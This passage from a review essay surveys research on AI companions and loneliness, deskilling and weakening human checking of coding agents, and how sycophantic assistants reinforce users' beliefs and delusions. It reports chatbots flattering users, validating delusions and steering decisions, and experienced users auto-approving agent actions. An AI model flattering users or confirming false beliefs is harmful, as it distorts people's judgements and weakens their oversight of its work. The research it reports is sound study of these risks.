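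Problematic use was uncommon. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental-health condition than those who stayed (74% against 47%), so the study may have lost some of the people most at risk.

Both motive and amount of use predicted problematic use, but motive predicted it better. In August 2024, the researchers asked how much people used AI to escape problems, for social contact, for entertainment, and to learn or get things done. People's average score across these four motives correlated at 0.55 with problematic use a year later. For frequency of use, the correlation was 0.22 when measured in June 2024 and 0.44 when measured in the same survey as problematic use. No single motive stood out once the analysis included all four. Even people who mainly wanted information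 or help with tasks scored higher on problematic use if that motive was strong.

The comparison is somewhat biased against amount of use. The motive score averages twelve questions, while amount of use is measured by a single question about how often people used their most-used platform, with no measure of hours. Random error in a single answer weakens its correlation with other measures, and averaging several answers reduces that error.

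Suh and colleagues think motivated users come to rely on AI to manage their feelings, and that this leads to problems. In their analysis, emotional use accounts for 60% of the link between motive and problematic use, and frequency of use accounts for 18%. But they measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the definitions overlap, since emotional use means using AI to manage feelings and the symptoms of problematic use include turning to AI to relieve anxiety.

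### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the topics in participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

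The table compares the two groups' changes in standard deviations.

| Outcome | 14 days without AI, relative to one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.099 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.164 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.183 |
| Number of people they interacted with each day | +0.153 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.130 (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.045 (not significant) |

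A fall of 0.099 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. Mood and general psychological well-being did not change detectably.

This doesn't contradict the month-long trials that found no effect on loneliness, because everyone in those trials kept talking to an AI.

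The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. The coefficient for account age, −0.109, is about as large as the average effect. Time spent using AI each day made no difference (0.002). One explanation is that an assistant gradually becomes part of people's routines, so removing it changes more for long-time users. But people were not randomly assigned to adopt ChatGPT early, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

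The main result is fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the effect they found. Effects detected in studies too small to detect them reliably tend to be overestimated. Participants also rated their own loneliness, knowing whether they had given up AI. More people finished the trial in the 14-day group (85.9%) than in the one-day group (74.3%). If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison exaggerates the benefit, though a reanalysis that weighted for dropout gave similar estimates.

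Some features of the trial would instead make the effect look smaller. About 19% of those who finished in the 14-day group broke the rule at least once. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded people who would have found it hardest to stop.

Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day group reported spending less time with AI than the others (−0.434). The usage logs that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. They give no firm evidence that abstaining for two weeks changed people's habits, though they are too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction. The larger loneliness figure at this point doesn't show that the benefit was growing, because it comes from a single survey that only 442 people answered.

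### How a work tool can displace people

People who use an assistant for practical tasks aren't looking for company, but losing it could still make them less lonely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the assistant displaces human help. Someone who wants a recipe might once have phoned a relative and talked about other things too. An assistant answers at once and never makes them feel like a burden, so they don't call, and the two have less contact without either of them intending it.

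Some participants described turning to people instead of AI during the trial, such as asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But participants in the 14-day group explicitly mentioned this in only 7.7% of their written answers. In 42.3%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, gives the idea some further support. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much giving up AI changed people's social lives after one week, and how much that change predicted loneliness at the end. The product of the two estimates was −0.025 for time spent socialising and −0.054 for satisfaction with social interactions.

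The order of measurement is better here than in the Character.AI study, because social life was measured a week before the final loneliness score. But random assignment guards against confounding only in the first step, the effect on social life. People who socialised more in the first week may have become less lonely for some other reason. The estimate for time socialising has a 95% interval from −0.057 to −0.001, which barely excludes zero. The estimate for satisfaction is larger but less informative, since being satisfied with one's social life is close to not being lonely. The researchers also describe the analysis as exploratory.

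The heaviest daily users didn't benefit most from stopping, although they should have if AI displaced contact with other people mainly by taking up time. This is indirect evidence that the displacement comes more from people losing occasions to ask each other for help.

Working time didn't change when people gave up AI, but they may have got less done in the same hours. Zhao and colleagues want developers to build assistants that encourage people to work and talk with one another. They don't recommend that people give up AI. OpenAI funded the payments to participants, but the researchers say it had no role in the study.

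### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

People in the removal trial volunteered, were paid to stop using AI and could return to it afterwards. None of these conditions applied when users of OpenAI's GPT-4o lost access to it. On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it brought GPT-4o back within days as an option. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) dates the final retirement to February 2026, when access through OpenAI's developer interface was due to end.

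In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the nine days starting 6 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed attachment. One professional called the model a partner in a creative business and described the lack of notice before its removal as a huge blow.

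Many users also objected to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that the forced change turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds the same themes in a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, where collective action accounts for 10.9% of posts and user rights and governance for 9.7%. The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to have the earlier model back.

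These studies show that some people felt the loss intensely, but not how many did. Lai's posts come from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical. Some may also have exaggerated their grief for an audience.

Grief alone doesn't establish dependence either, because people can miss something they were able to give up. The posts about disrupted work are stronger evidence of dependence, although a replacement tool can solve that problem. The protests are also compatible with the removal trial, because giving up assistants can make practical users slightly less lonely on average while losing one particular model hurts a small group who had grown attached to it.

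Users differ in what they think they have lost when a companion app closes. In research by Banks on the closure of the app Soulmate, discussed by Lai, some users saw their companion as portable and tried to recreate it on another service, while others saw it as bound to the app and grieved as they would for a death.

### Who may change the relationship?

The philosopher Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the moral problem begins before any update. The company that provides a companion is a third party to the user's conversations with it. The company decides how the companion behaves, and can change that behavior or withdraw the companion altogether without the user's agreement.

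Lange argues that commitment, trust and reconciliation in a personal relationship require three conditions. Each party's contributions must be their own, no outsider may control how either party behaves, and no outsider may replace one of them while the relationship continues. AI companions meet none of these conditions. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed sexual roleplay from its app, and users returned to what they described as a different person. They could complain to the companion, but the company had made the decision.

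Lange calls the company's position "unilateral relationship revision power". Having this power isn't wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. The wrong lies in combining it with a product designed to make people expect a personal relationship. His argument has two steps:

1. Someone who deliberately encourages others to rely on them takes on obligations. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape them by pointing out that she never promised anything.
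2. It is a further wrong to design something that leads people to expect commitment when its structure can't support that expectation. This holds even if the company never releases a harmful update.

He considers this wrong "pro tanto", meaning there is a serious moral reason against such designs but other reasons can outweigh it.

Lange proposes three design principles, which are commitment calibration, structural separation and continuity assurance. Commitment calibration follows most directly from the argument, because a company shouldn't encourage expectations it can't honour. For example, an assistant that may change next month shouldn't suggest that it will always be there. Structural separation would limit the concentration of power in the company, for example by keeping decisions about a companion's personality away from staff responsible for revenue. Continuity assurance could include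 notice of changes, a period when the old version stays available, or a way to move a companion elsewhere. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users initially got little of this.

Lange argues that the design produces the expectations even when users know they are talking to a company's product, and that knowing who made a decision doesn't give them anyone in the conversation to hold responsible for it. He compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian courts Roxane with words that Cyrano supplies. Christian couldn't answer for those words even if Roxane knew Cyrano had written them.

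A stronger reply is that users need companies to have this power. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it validated harmful ideas, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. A companion that no company could revise would have kept such a fault. Lange can accept this, because other considerations can outweigh a pro tanto wrong, and his principles restrict how companies use the power without abolishing it.

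The reply still creates a difficulty for continuity assurance. If an assistant's manner makes people dependent, keeping the old version available prolongs the dependence, and the users most affected will be the ones who ask for the old version. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Commitment calibration avoids this conflict because it limits the attachment before anyone has to decide whether to break it.

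## Do people lose skill and stop checking as they hand work to AI?

Handing work to an AI system can affect people in three separate ways. They can lose a skill when they stop practising it. Beginners may never learn a skill if AI does the work that would have taught it. People may also check the AI's work less as they come to trust it, even if they could still find its mistakes.

These effects require different tests. To detect skill decay, researchers have to measure how experienced people perform when they go back to working without AI. To detect a failure to learn, they need a comparison group that learned without AI. To detect weaker checking, they need to know which errors the AI made and how many of them people caught.

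### How good results can hide all three

Organisations usually assess finished work produced with AI available, and that work can look good while any of the three effects is under way. Heydari gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while the same people's unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of AI seems to have grown from 10 points to 15, although people do worse both with and without it.

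A beginner's failure to learn is hard to notice because they can submit working code without understanding it. Weaker checking is also hard to notice, because it barely changes the average quality of the work if the AI is usually right. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 100. Someone who catches nine in ten of these errors delivers sound work 99.9% of the time, compared with 99% for someone who never checks. A manager who reviewed 50 finished tasks from each would probably find no serious errors.

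Good average results are still worth having. Heydari describes a mammography trial in which AI support cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44.3% with a similar cancer detection rate. But the trial doesn't show how well those radiologists would read scans alone after years of using AI support.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether 19 doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after they started using AI. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors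 still did many examinations without it.

In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% in examinations with AI, 2.9 points higher than in those without it. This was still 3.1 points below the doctors' rate before they had AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard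 to support without checking whether the doctors in those comparison groups had used AI.

A change in the mix of patients could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even without any loss of skill. Adjusting for age and sex only partly addresses this, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

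The before-and-after design has other weaknesses. Zhou points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as expected if their early results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

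Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse in attention might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but the study can't separate the two. Other researchers read the colonoscopy evidence more favourably. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, calls work by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

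### Finishing the task without learning it

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can assign beginners to work with or without AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read Trio code and find errors in it.

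Programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had worked alone (p = 0.010). The paper calls this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 who worked alone ran out of time.

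The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find errors. Failing to learn this skill is worrying because programmers need it to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
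|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

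The people who learned most used AI to understand the code, even if AI had also written it. Those who asked only about concepts took just 2.5 minutes longer on average than those who handed all the work to AI. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. The two people who scored 86% on the quiz may have been more curious or more able, in which case telling others to copy them would help less than their scores suggest. People also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

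Heydari describes a school experiment in which Bastani and colleagues directly tested whether the form of AI help matters. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but once they lost access, they did worse than students who had never had it. A tutoring version of the same model, built with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this loss.

Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI gave consultants without technical training new data science abilities, which disappeared when they lost access to it. Whether the consultants lost skill depends on how their abilities afterward compared with those they had before using AI, and they may have been no worse off.

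### Approving more and interrupting more

Experienced users of coding agents check each step less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's agent Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and can interrupt it while it works.

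People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner approves every action in advance and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This can be sensible, because someone who has to approve a hundred harmless file edits may stop reading them, and would then be no safer than someone who approved them automatically and watched for trouble. Anthropic also found that its own employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.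 The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may simply have had less to correct.

The same figures are also consistent with complacency. The news site The Decoder reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, and the rise is only four turns in every hundred. Turns also get longer when an agent works alone, which gives people more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. If new users resembled these novices and experienced users resembled these experts, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This comparison is rough because the later study rated how well people understood a task, not how long they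 had used the product.

Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching errors. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

It's also uncertain whether experience itself changed how people supervise. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred from the start to let the agent run. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which require more input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

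Some of the checking also moves to the agent. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but can't catch errors the agent makes confidently.

### Looking for errors that people miss

To tell better supervision from complacency, researchers would have to measure what share of an agent's serious errors users catch as they gain experience. They could plant known errors and count how many users miss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with an assistant in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model whose answers contained plausible false information.

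People who let more errors through often skipped reading the task at the start, copied and pasted whole passages and kept returning to the model's answers, while those who caught more errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some people hesitated over a false answer, asked the model a follow-up question and then accepted the answer anyway. Asking a follow-up question doesn't prove that someone has checked the answer, particularly if the only source they consult is the model that made the mistake.

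These behaviours were associated with overreliance in a single session of about an hour and a half, so they don't show that people move from careful reading to blind copying over months. Copying a passage can also be reasonable if the person has good grounds to think it correct.

### When losing a skill does little harm

Many adults can no longer do long division on paper, and this rarely matters. A calculator is almost always at hand and almost always right, and nobody relies on its user to check its arithmetic. Similarly, a city commuter who depends on satellite navigation loses only half an hour if it fails, but a mountain guide who can't find the way without it could endanger the whole party.

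Dependence on a tool becomes harmful when the tool can fail or disappear at a time when the person needs the skill. How often the tool must be available for the person to benefit overall depends on how much it helps and how much skill they lose. In Heydari's example, people who use AI end up scoring 85 with it and 70 without it, but would have stayed at 80 had they never used it. They come out ahead on average only if AI is available more than two-thirds of the time. But the average is a poor guide where failures are dangerous, because a surgeon can't make up for a disaster by doing slightly better in many other operations.

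Dependence is also harmful when a person's job is to catch the tool's errors, because they need the skill even if the tool is always available. For example, a programmer who approves an agent's code without understanding it provides no protection against its errors.

The later Anthropic study suggests that users' understanding matters when an agent runs into trouble. Among sessions with clear signs of failure, such as errors or failed tests, experts still reached verified success in 15%, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, while the other groups abandoned 5% to 7%. However, a Claude model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may have been rated more expert because they rescued the session.

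People often use AI where errors matter. Anthropic (2026) gave a Stanford group access to aggregated data on Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and the group found that over half involved handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it. Adapting output is better than copying it blindly, but people can reword an answer without noticing that it is wrong.

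### Practising without AI

One safeguard is to have people do some of the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is direct evidence that this works for beginners, at least over an hour, since the group without AI learned more. However, four of the 26 people in that group didn't finish. In a pilot with 20 people, the group without AI was also significantly slower.

It may be hard to get people to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. These were paid online workers who wanted to finish, and employees with a deadline may feel much the same. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to make sure people worked without it.

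In the Polish study, expert doctors' detection rate fell after AI arrived, even though nearly half of the examinations counted in that period were done without it. If AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work isn't enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need to learn what they missed, for example through a second examination or a review of recordings, but the study didn't test this.

### Attempting the task first

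Designers can instead change how the AI gives help. A "cognitive forcing function" is a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by hiding the AI's suggestion until they have committed to their own. Heydari cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interfaces reduced overreliance but took more effort. Liu and colleagues add that these interfaces may make people reject good advice.

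Attaching an explanation to each answer doesn't work as well. Bansal and colleagues, also cited by Heydari, found that explanations made people accept more recommendations without making them better at telling which were correct. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who got explanations did well on the quiz, but they had asked for them. Someone who asks why a piece of code works is already trying to understand it, whereas an unrequested explanation may only reassure them.

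Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily preserve skill. Prompting people to think first can lead them to reject a wrong answer without keeping them in practice over a year of AI use. The school experiment comes closer to testing whether skill lasts, because it measured what students could do after the help ended. The guided tutor largely prevented the loss of skill.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action a coding agent takes, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product that these rules would slow down, but its objection is reasonable if people approve actions without reading them. An agent could instead ask the user to predict what a change will do, but only before changes that are hard to undo. This would take less effort than approving every action and would give the user some practice at finding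 errors.

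## How does an assistant's influence over beliefs and decisions grow?

A programmer can test an assistant's code by running it, but someone who asks whether her manager is trying to push her out can't check the answer that way, so she may treat the assistant's agreement as evidence. If it agreed only because of how she phrased the question, she has learned nothing about her manager, but she may return to the assistant more convinced of her suspicion.

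### Counting an echo as evidence

This process can run in a loop. A user states a view, and the assistant adapts its reply to that view, either through sycophancy or by answering within the user's framing. The user takes the reply as independent support and returns with a stronger view, and the assistant adapts to that one too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how far this can go. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

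new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the user is 20% sure that her manager wants her gone, or odds of 0.25. She assumes the assistant would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 60% of the time if she were wrong, so the ratio is 1.5. Each agreeing reply multiplies her odds by 1.5. After five, her odds are 0.25 × 1.5^5, or about 1.9, so she is about 65% sure.

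But if the assistant would have agreed either way, the true ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at 20%. Even if the first reply contained real evidence, the other four would only repeat it, so her belief should rise only to 27%.

| Agreeing replies | She counts each as new evidence | Only the first is evidence | All are echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 20% |
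| 3 | 46% | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 56% | 27% | 20% |
| 5 | 65% | 27% | 20% |

The example leaves out how the user's growing confidence affects the assistant's next reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this effect. The simulated user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question. She states an opinion in each of 100 rounds, and is more likely to pick the side she currently favours. The assistant replies with one piece of evidence. When it is sycophantic, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if that evidence is false. Otherwise it picks a true item at random.

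When the assistant was sycophantic in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point. With an impartial assistant, hardly any did. Sycophancy in just one reply out of ten significantly raised the rate. The simulated assistant was not trying to promote a particular answer, and the belief users settled on depended largely on what they happened to say early on. Chandra and colleagues also tried limiting the assistant to true evidence and making users aware that it might be sycophantic. Both changes helped, but neither solved the problem, because an assistant can mislead by choosing which true things to mention.

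These users reason perfectly but have no other source of information. A real person might ask a colleague or lose interest well before the hundredth round.

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeated use can also narrow what people ask, so that their confidence grows without new information. The worried employee might first ask whether her manager wants her gone, and a week later ask how to document it. An assistant can answer the second question accurately without examining the assumption behind it. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer this as a framework for research and have not tested it.

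### What one conversation can do

Experiments show that an assistant can affect people's confidence within minutes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and how sure they were, and the AI then showed them another sequence.

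In an experiment where people tried to find the rule behind number sequences, 29.5% of those shown random even numbers, chosen without regard to their guess, found it. Only 5.9% found it with ordinary GPT-5.1, and 8.4% with a version told to supply sequences that fitted their guess. Someone who thinks the rule is "increasing by two" learns nothing from seeing 8-10-12, but may feel surer. Ordinary GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did.

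Of the people who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1% found the rule, so disagreement was less useful than information that didn't depend on the guess. But the group that saw random numbers also had the most dropouts. About 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences. If the people who dropped out were the ones who were struggling, the random-number group's success rate is too high.

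Batista and Griffiths also describe two experiments closer to everyday conversation. Rathje and colleagues found that brief chats with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace.

Sycophancy's effect on how people view their conflicts may depend on what it is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. Among 1,099 people who each had a single conversation about a conflict, those who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral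 one.

### Three weeks of agreement

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the effects of sycophancy build up. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreeing could do harm.

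People's certainty in their own perspective was similar in the sycophantic and neutral groups and did not rise over the three weeks. This is evidence against the idea that repeated agreement makes people ever surer of themselves. The two groups' intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenged group, which suggests that pushback lowers certainty more than agreement raises it.

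Participants generally preferred to get advice from close friends and family rather than the assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted, so most of it did not take three weeks to build up. The sycophantic group also had stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice. The feeling of being understood by the assistant grew over time, and faster in the sycophantic group, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

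An assistant can therefore gain influence without making people more certain, if they consult it more readily and follow its advice more often. However, the trial measured preferences and intentions, and people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did. They were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but this was an exploratory outcome.

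The trial is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of sycophancy make ordinary users more certain of their views in general. It is a weaker test of the loop, because participants picked a topic from a list of 16 for each conversation and nobody discussed a single belief through 12 rounds of agreement.

### When false beliefs grow on both sides

The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had scheduled conversations about topics from a list. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied people who had returned to the same beliefs over thousands of messages. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated logs containing 390,447 messages. Most came through a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had made it conscious.

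A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. By these labels, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each such message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. The effects add up when a new one begins before the last has faded, as in the simple equation for accumulation.

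The model separates four kinds of influence. Strength and average influence are measured in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. Half-life is the number of turns the affected party takes before the influence falls by half.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
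| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost immediately, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again.

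In the worked example, the assistant agrees five times because the user states her view five times, but in these logs the chatbot often kept supporting an idea because it had already endorsed it. A user could take that consistency as further confirmation. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether an assistant avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

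The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that users developed their delusions by themselves and the chatbot only echoed them. Removing the chatbot's influence on users from the statistical model made it fit the data significantly worse. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what users write next, but not that they cause it. If a conversation turns to a user's theory of conscious machines, both sides will probably write about it for a while, and each side's messages will predict the other's even if the user's belief stays the same.

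The labelling may also add to the apparent influence. The language model read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional message could make it more likely to label the next few as delusional. Mehta and colleagues assume in their model that the labels contain no errors. Everyone in the sample had suffered delusions, so the study can't show how often ordinary conversations develop this way, or whether these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

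### Beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions go against those values.

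Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic need above nature, although she cares more about nature. Or it could distort her action by drafting a public comment that she submits even though it doesn't express her position.

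A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each distortion. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. For beliefs, leaving a minor error uncorrected counts as mild, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. For actions, a user who asks whether to send a message now is a mild case, and one who hands over many decisions across different parts of life is a severe one. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

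| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

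The researchers think these last figures are probably a lower bound, since many people never tell an assistant that its advice turned out badly. But at such low rates, false alarms matter. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce as many cases as the study found for beliefs. The researchers report that the classifier came within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, which is too coarse a measure to rule out that error rate. They also found some clear mistakes, including several conversations flagged because users treated Claude as a master when the users had actually made Claude call them master.

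Distortion of beliefs mostly escalated within a conversation, as users looked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Claude usually validated what users already thought and rarely invented facts, which fits the loop well. Distortion of values and actions usually stayed at a steady level. In one pattern, users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, sent them with few or no changes and came back for more. An assistant's influence on decisions can therefore grow because a person hands over more of them, even if no request is more serious than the last.

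### Change over time and users' ratings

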